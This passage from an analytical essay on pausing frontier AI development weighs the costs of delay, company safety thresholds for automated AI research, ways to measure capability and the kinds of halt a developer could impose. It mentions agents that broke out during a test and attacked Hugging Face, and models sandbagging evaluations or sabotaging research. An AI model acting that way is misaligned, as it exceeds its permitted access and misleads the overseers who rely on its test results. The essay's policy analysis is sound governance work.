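Extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce risk, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how well it does so. In the scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the risk that Gan's monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all computing power on safety, this would take about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the plan allows for safety work and development together.

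In this model, a pause would slightly increase risk if safety research achieved nothing, because the next steps would be just as dangerous when they came and existing AI systems would have had more months to cause harm. The extra time would also help little if the lessons from today's systems didn't apply to stronger ones.

A company could also waste a pause. One option on the AI Futures Project's list is a pause in which all computing power goes to customers, leaving none for dedicated safety research. A delay can also be too short. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. At the rate in Gan's scenario, ordinary safety work would reduce the danger by about a fifth in those 84 days.

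A ban on all research use could rule out the AI systems most useful for safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and wants a pause to give AI systems time to do the same work. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says safe development needs progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge the risk, and the ability to hold back capability when necessary. Holding back capability gives the other two time to develop. If a rule also stopped AI from doing safety research, people would need a much longer pause to make the same progress.

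Allowing safety research during a pause creates a loophole, because legitimate safety research can also make models more capable, and an outsider may struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who support a global halt, would avoid current alignment research altogether and first try to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

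It would be hard to hold back AI for that long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow these improvements, and automated research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could plausibly hold for a few years but doubts they could hold for decades.

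### The cost of waiting

Even a perfectly organised pause would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which shows the harm that delay can do. Every year of waiting could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented, and those harms are permanent too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this point to argue for short pauses. As Carlsmith explains the argument, people alive today risk dying during the delay, before safe superintelligence can greatly extend their lives. A year's delay benefits them only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than their risk of dying that year. Even a 99% risk doesn't justify a long pause by itself, because the case for another year depends on how quickly the risk is falling. Bostrom concludes that people alive today should usually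 want a delay of a few years at most.

Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument but gets a different answer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, whereas Bostrom uses 2.5%. Carlsmith also wants to count future generations. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed all these other dangers at once, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

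To see how much these numbers matter, suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. The table shows how many years of delay would be worthwhile.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year | Safety work removes a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points (Bostrom's death rate) | 0 years | 3 years |
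| 0.75 points (Carlsmith's death rate) | 10 years | 6 years |
| 0.1 points (other threats to civilisation) | 29 years | 11 years |

People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore still disagree about whether to pause for decades or not at all. Carlsmith thinks a pause of at least a few years would be worthwhile in an ideal world, because the early safety work would probably bring the largest gains.

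This is also a problem for a pause that lasts "until safety is shown". Carlsmith criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof, or who would keep waiting at a 1% risk without asking how fast that risk was falling. At some point, waiting another year does more harm than good. Carlsmith prefers checks at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer could meet, over one long pause that supposedly solves the problem permanently.

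One reply to the medical argument is that medical progress is often limited by something other than intelligence. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's own essay on recursive self-improvement, where the company notes that more intelligence can't reveal "what a drug does over decades of use". If clinical trials are the main bottleneck, faster AI research would save fewer lives than its supporters hope. But a pause could still delay treatments, because if AI discovers a drug a year later, its trials usually start a year later too, unless researchers already have more good candidates than they can test.

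The effects of a pause also depend on what it stops. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a halt to the use of AI for AI research. Developers could also build narrower systems for medicine that don't act independently across many fields. Carlsmith thinks such systems could provide some of the benefits of more general AI, but expects that relying on them would lose more of those benefits than their advocates hope.

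A real pause could have other drawbacks. The danger from other sources might rise in the meantime, for instance if AI that is already available makes biological weapons easier to build. Carlsmith is especially worried that a global pause would concentrate power, because enforcing it might require one dominant country or a single international project. A pause could also let authoritarian states catch up. Carlsmith still supports building the ability to stop, but accepts that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits of pausing, even while a significant risk from AI remains.

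### Which pause the argument supports

The concerns about testing time and inherited flaws mainly support halting the use of these systems for AI research. Summarising a contract for a customer doesn't speed up the development of the next model. But some customers do build AI, as Conitzer did on a small scale. A company that stopped its own research use but sold the same ability to other developers would partly defeat the purpose of the halt.

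The risk of permanent harm is a reason for caution about both public release and internal use. A criminal could misuse a public model, and an internal model could escape or help build something worse. Public release is easiest to reverse when the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch off access. It can't take back copies of a model that it has let anyone download.

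The argument about extra time gives the least support to a pause that covers only public release. Such a pause would free the chips that now serve customers, and a company could use them for safety research or to build the next model sooner. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Without a rule about where the chips go, the pause could speed up the research it is supposed to slow. A company that paused release would also learn less from how people use its models.

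A ban on public release or research use would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. A pause that lasts until safety is shown would still require a great deal of testing.

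## Deciding when a system has crossed the line

A conditional pause requires someone to decide how good at AI research a system must be to trigger it, and how to measure that ability. The three leading companies have each tried to do this in a published safety framework, promising extra precautions once their models reach certain levels of ability, including at least one level for AI research. They can change these frameworks when they like, and all three worked on new versions in 2026.

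### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has one threshold for automated research, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's levels are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), which the company revised in April 2026. The table uses the versions dated in parentheses.

| Company and level | What models must be able to do, or have done | What the company then does |
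|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or "double the rate of progress" in AI | Improves security, logs all critical AI development work, tests alignment and publishes risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Improves security |
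| OpenAI, Critical | Act as "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google | Have made AI progress substantially faster than before, or do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Improves security and reviews the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

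Google DeepMind extended its reviews to internal use because "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk", in a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes. But only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do, but crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige it to stop anything.

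OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but its framework does not define that standard. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, makes the same criticism and adds that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist" either, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks.

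OpenAI's speed test would also trigger a halt late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If research ran at five times the 2024 pace and the company waited three months before calling this sustained, it would already have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of models takes four weeks at that speed, so the company would have built about three generations before the halt began.

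Anthropic's test allows it to act on a doubling in the rate of progress that it merely expects. But doubling the rate is harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow 3-fold in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Progress at twice that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grew 3-fold, algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, this takes about six times as much research labour. The fourfold output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March would make overall progress only about 1.65 times as fast, even if it were fully equivalent to having four times the staff. AI could therefore greatly change how researchers work while the company remained well short of its threshold.

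### Which models have reached them

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed what was then its first AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level threshold, just as its models were getting close to it. The present threshold concerns the entire research staff. There may be good reasons for the change, and Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

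OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High for self-improvement in February 2026, and Google DeepMind found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's thresholds for AI research. Those ratings are old for this field. OpenAI has since rated a model, Astra, Critical for hacking, not self-improvement. It concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

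Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical rating for hacking calls for the same halt as a Critical rating for self-improvement. OpenAI described stronger safeguards and prepared Astra for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework in August, as Astra neared the threshold. A threshold that a company sets for itself can evidently serve as a warning, but it is less reliable as a way to make the company stop.

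### The Beijing red line

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a list of red lines for AI. One red line rules out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers a system that creates new systems at least as capable as itself.

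Whether a system crosses this line depends on human supervision rather than a test score, so a fairly weak model that retrained itself unsupervised would cross it, while a brilliant one that worked under close supervision might not. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. It is hard to decide what counts as approval.

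A rule requiring human approval would need to list the decisions that a person has to make, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model access to the training code, and state what that person must understand first. If a manager could approve a year of automated research once and leave the rest to the AI, almost any company could comply. If a person had to approve every change to the code, and agents proposed 400 changes in an eight-hour day, one reviewer would have 72 seconds for each and would probably end up approving whatever another AI had recommended.

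Approving a task also doesn't mean approving everything an agent does to complete it. OpenAI's staff approved the hacking test in July 2026, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

The signatories wrote that no system should be *able* to improve itself, which makes the rule even stricter. A company would have to show that its model couldn't improve itself, not just that a person had approved each improvement. Showing this would again require measuring the model's ability.

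### Benchmarks for research engineering

The most direct way to measure a model's research ability is to give it research to do. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a training program run faster. Evaluators give the model tools, chips and a time limit, then compare its score with human experts' scores on the same tasks. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts made better use of extra time and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

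Models have improved a great deal since then. On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview reached a 52-fold speedup. The test has no maximum score, but it is no longer much use as a trigger for a pause. Models are far past the human level on it, and nobody knows whether a speedup of 52-fold or 500-fold would indicate that a model can run a whole research programme.

Tests with a maximum score become less useful as models approach it. Understanding AI reports that on the general-knowledge test MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without having seen the answer key, and companies have stopped reporting the results. If a pause depended on such a test, the last few points before the threshold would be mostly noise.

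One way around this is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to place models and tests on one scale, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The evaluators fit C and D to all the results at once, so they can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. They still need some tests that are hard for the newest models.

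Anthropic adopted a version of this index for its evaluations. The index suits a threshold that depends on the rate of progress, but it can't show why that rate changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's threshold requires that automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Judging this means separating the effect of automated research from that of more staff and more chips, which Anthropic does itself.

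All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, if it had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. Testers can also underestimate a model by accident. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A company also has little incentive to draw out a model's best performance if a high score would force it to pause.

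### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's test results as a length of time, which makes them easier to picture. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of software tasks, then has agents attempt the same tasks. Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, however long the agent itself takes.

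Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the work. An agent that must complete ten such tasks in a row, with no one to catch its mistakes, would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If a computer can check each result, five independent attempts at one task give a 97% chance that at least one works. Much of AI engineering is easy to check this way, so agents with a modest time horizon could already automate a lot of it. The choice of which problem to study is much harder to check.

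The time horizon is also hard to measure for the most capable models. According to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, METR could not reliably measure an early version of Mythos Preview because it had too few tasks that were long enough. Longer tasks are expensive to make. To add one that takes a month, METR would have to find several experts willing to spend a month on it to get a good estimate, and there could be a new model to test by the time they finished.

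### Speed-up trials and staff surveys

A randomised trial can measure whether a company's research is going faster, which neither kind of test does. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's speed, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions.

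These trials are getting harder to run. METR found in early 2026 that many programmers would no longer submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so without them the trial underestimates the speed-up. Once AI runs whole projects that nobody would have attempted alone, researchers can't sensibly repeat the same work without AI for comparison.

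Surveys are much easier to run. A company can ask its researchers every month how much more they get done with AI, and researchers know things about the models that no test covers. But employees who interpret a question differently could give very different answers about the same model. Anthropic's policy caused similar confusion early in 2026, when readers could not tell whether its threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the rate of progress.

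Employees answering the survey may also own shares in the company, or not want their answer to stop their colleagues' work. Someone who has used AI every day for two years may have got used to its progress, and notice only a small improvement when comparing each month's model with the previous month's. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post suggested that outsiders write the survey they would like the labs to use, which would help with the wording but not with the incentives.

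### The dispute over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare how well their models predict unseen text, a measure that doesn't depend on particular skills (Pachocki, 2026). A model that has only been through pretraining gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity summarises how well those probabilities predict the words that actually come, and a lower number is better.

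Take the two-word text "good morning". Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.1, and then gives "morning" a probability of 0.4 once it has seen "good". For two words,

perplexity = 1 / √(p₁ × p₂) = 1 / √(0.1 × 0.4) = 5

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A better model might give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, for a perplexity of 2.5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss. Here it falls from 1.61 to 0.92.

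Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because their models may split text into different pieces, called tokens, which can be shorter than words. In the same example, if the first model split "morning" in two and gave the whole text the same total probability of 0.04, the average would run over three pieces instead of two. Its perplexity would drop to 2.9, even though it would be no better at predicting the text. A fair comparison would require everyone to use the same text and count in the same units, such as characters.

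Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's own models. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

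On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, using perplexity as a shared measure. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

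Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised three objections. The most serious is that perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, gives Kaplan's examples: GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

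OpenAI's graph supports this objection. As thezvi observes, pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models became far more useful over that period, but almost none of that improvement would have counted toward a perplexity limit.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss, but also how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

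The AI Futures Project supports OpenAI's idea, although it wants AI research to stop much sooner. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that the measure is easy to game. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to words containing Z. They expect competent auditors to catch tricks that obvious, though subtler ones could be hard even to define. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. While a limit held, companies could keep discovering better methods and save them up, so capability could jump if a company broke the limit or the labs relaxed it.

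Larsen and colleagues still think a flawed limit would be better than none, because it would slow one part of development and give the labs a standard to improve. That seems right for pacing, but less convincing for a pause that should begin when AI can do AI research, because perplexity doesn't measure that ability. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI speeds up research, which is closer to that ability but also the hardest to measure.

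One advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it reflects the better algorithms and data that let a company do more with the same chips. Training compute is easy to count but increasingly misleading. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. A trigger at 10^26 operations would have missed those models.

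### False alarms and missed crossings

No measurement will be exactly right, so a pause needs a rule for doubtful cases. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, through delayed benefits and lost ground to competitors, and let M be the harm from missing a crossing. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the model has crossed the line is above F / (F + M). If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should stop when that probability is above about 5%.

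Suppose one of 20 models has crossed the line, and a test catches 90% of real crossings but wrongly flags 10% of the other models. The test would probably flag the dangerous model, but it would also flag about two harmless ones. Each alarm would have a 32% chance of being real, which is high enough that stopping would still be the right choice every time. But after a couple of unnecessary pauses, people might well stop taking the alarm seriously.

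A model that passes this test has only a 0.6% chance of having crossed the line. If the test caught only 30% of real crossings because of sandbagging, that chance would rise to about 4%, close to the point where the company should stop anyway. So a pass is reassuring only if there is good reason to think the test would have caught a dangerous model.

OpenAI's hacking thresholds illustrate the problem because their wording allowed two readings. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI still treated GPT-5.6 as High, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if breaking out and attacking another company didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Others thought Critical might require a more severe flaw, such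 as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. It first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, and further tests confirmed it. A rule for AI research could work the same way, with a pause applying unless the developer shows that the model is below the line. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that such a rule would start a pause quite soon. Supporters of a pause would welcome that, but opponents could reasonably reply that starting a pause would then depend as much on the quality of the tests as on the model's ability.

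A graded scale makes false alarms less of a problem, because an early alarm can bring a mild duty. Two weeks of unnecessary testing is much easier to accept than a six-month delay, so evaluators can set the first level low. Further levels could bring closer monitoring, then limits on research use, and finally a halt. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties. Google DeepMind (2025) has already done something similar. In April 2026 it updated the announcement of its framework to introduce "tracked" levels below the critical ones in some areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer welcomed the new levels but objected that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

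A graded scale also fits the way research ability grows, because AI has taken over AI research one task at a time and no single test result separates a good assistant from an independent researcher. But with a single line, everyone knows what happens when a model crosses it, which matters if rival companies or countries have to stop together. With many small steps, a company can always argue that its model is only slightly beyond the last acceptable one. So even a graded scale needs one level at which research use stops, and developers would have to agree on that level before any of them had a model close enough to it to want it moved.

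## What would be stopped: release, internal use, research use or computing power

If a model reaches the level of AI research ability that triggers a pause, its developer could stop selling it, stop using it for anything, stop using it for AI research, stop training the next model, or cut the computing power that goes into research. These options differ greatly in how much they slow the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones, and stopping sales slows it least.

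### Public release

Anthropic has paused the release of new frontier models. In November 2026 Amodei announced that general release would wait until the company's filters against misuse had improved. The company continued research on future models, although its next large training run also started late.

The same month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Axios's sources were anonymous,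 but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to the sources, the unreleased models had also advanced rapidly in AI research, and a halt on release would still let the companies use them for it.

A halt on release keeps the model away from criminals, and also from competitors who would train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from. Withholding a model has much the same effect even if the company that built it doesn't slow down. A release halt may therefore benefit the leading company, because it can hold back competitors while the leader's own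 research continues.

Whether the halt speeds up that research depends partly on what happens to the chips. Anthropic's pause covers new models, so customers keep using the old ones and few chips become free. A company that withdrew its models altogether would free more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% for capability research. If it moved the customers' share to capability research, its researchers would have about 30% more computing power.

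A company could also sell the model's work without giving customers direct access to the model. Some of the people who spoke to Mills would keep the strongest systems inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science or mathematics. That may be a sensible way to prevent misuse, but the halt wouldn't stop much if such products don't count as release.

### All internal deployment

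A stricter rule would also stop the company's own staff from using the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one detailed version. Before using a new model, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact numbers that make up the model. For a fixed period after that, the developer could test the model for safety and continue training it, but could not use it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

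The hash identifies one exact version, so the company can't test one model and then use a different one. The rule covers any model that is substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait. Comparing each model with the previous version instead would let a company make ten small improvements in a row without ever waiting. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for instance if a harmful model was already doing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

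This is easier to enforce than a ban on research use alone, because nobody has to decide whether a piece of work counts as AI research. It also keeps an untested model from getting broad access to the company's systems. But it also stops useful work, and the two exemptions are large. "Training" includes reinforcement learning, which can involve running the model on a huge scale. Safety testing is risky too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

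The rule leaves public release to a separate decision. In principle, customers could get a new model before the developer's own engineers did, and some customers do AI research. A uniform rule would close that gap by covering use inside and outside the company.

### Research use

Anthropic is now trying a narrower halt on research use. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" for 14 days after training, according to a passage from Amodei's essay that Häggström quotes. During those days, Anthropic will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time.

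Amodei proposes legislation that would apply a wait of 60 to 90 days to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Under either version, the company could still release the new model at once, use it for safety research, and continue capability research with the previous model.

Some of the terms are vague. Developers keep adjusting a model long after it first becomes useful, so they need a rule for when training has ended. They also need a rule for how much better a model must be to count.

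A bill introduced in California on December 8, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, is more specific. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its waiting period would start when the developer last changed the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. During the wait, the developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI R&D, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The bill does not yet set the length of the wait. Even a small safety fix would restart the wait, which might discourage a company from making one near the end.

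Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they found two serious ways round it. First, the bill covers only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below this limit may already be better than an older, larger model that has completed the wait of several months. A company could therefore follow the rule and do its research with the newest small model. Second, a company could leave the research to startups, which could use its latest model without waiting and might pass the results back.

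Even an honest company would have trouble separating AI R&D from other work. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in a data-filtering program may also improve the next model. An auditor would have to work out which of the model's many daily tasks counted as AI R&D.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, with companies using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They expect this to slow research, and they also expect an older model to be less able to sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims.

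A freeze goes further still by barring companies from using any model above a set level of capability for AI R&D. That level stays fixed until somebody raises it, whereas under a waiting period the permitted level keeps rising because every model eventually becomes available. A freeze is therefore much closer to a pause that lasts until evaluators have shown a system to be safe. It also relies much more on capability tests, since enforcing a waiting period mostly requires checking how much time has passed.

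### New training runs

Another option is to stop training the next model. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

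In one respect this is closer to a conditional pause than the 14-day wait is, because it ends only when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and smaller-scale research has continued.

A halt on training prevents companies from building a stronger model, so nobody can steal or misuse one. But companies can still use the models they already have to run experiments and write code. If the halt covers only pretraining, they can also make those models more capable with reinforcement learning. A halt on only large training runs would still let them test their ideas in many small ones.

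Capability may also jump when a pause on training ends. During the pause, researchers can keep finding better methods and companies can keep buying chips, and afterwards they can use all of this at once. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. annawang gives it as one reason not to block training during a wait. Another is that developers would submit fewer versions of a model for testing if each one delayed the next.

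According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restricting training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies get around it, and if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. Ending a halt gradually would therefore reduce the problem. So would stopping experiments as well as large training runs, since researchers would then have fewer new methods saved up when the halt ended.

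A pause in which all computing power goes to customers would stop training for a short time. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. It is probably the easiest kind of pause to understand.

### Computing power for capability research

A compute cap limits capability research directly but leaves the company free to choose which models it uses and when it trains them. Larsen and Dean propose capping this research at 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its compute for capability research, counting the 2% that goes to customer conversations it later trains on. The other 34% goes to customers, filters against misuse and other research, or sits idle. Under the cap, the company would keep all its chips but move most of the compute used for capability research to customers and safety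 work.

Deciding what counts as safety work is the difficult part. Larsen and Dean would apply the cap to any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and would exempt only research with very little effect on capability. This would stop developers from avoiding the cap by labelling capability work as safety work, but it would also restrict some useful safety research, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably and so makes it a better product.

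The August proposal would instead require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that each company published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge what the research was for. A company would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, since its rivals could read it. But if a useful capability improvement were published this way, every company would have it.

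In a longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) list ways to cheat, including using computing power outside the company and labelling capability research as something else. Limits on research use can also be evaded. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company can break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors, so all these rules depend on auditing.

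Larsen and Dean would take computing power away from capability research, whereas Gan's early-safety plan takes it from customers. Gan also tested rules that take it from both. The best of these was less than one percentage point safer than taking it from customers alone, with the same limit on how much customers lose. This gain may seem surprisingly small to people who want to slow research, but it comes from a model in which safety research works fairly well and both plans use the computing power they take for that research. If safety research were much less productive, or needed calendar time more than computing power, slowing capability research could matter more.

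### How much time each halt would buy

The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if all progress stopped during a waiting period.

| Wait | 180-day generation | 90-day generation | 30-day generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% longer | 16% longer | 47% longer |
| 60 days | 33% longer | 67% longer | 200% longer |
| 90 days | 50% longer | 100% longer | 300% longer |

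The same wait matters more as development speeds up, which is useful in a rule meant to prevent a runaway loop. But progress would not stop, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *W* days, the company does work that would have taken only *W*/*g* days with the new model, so

days lost = W × (1 − 1/g)

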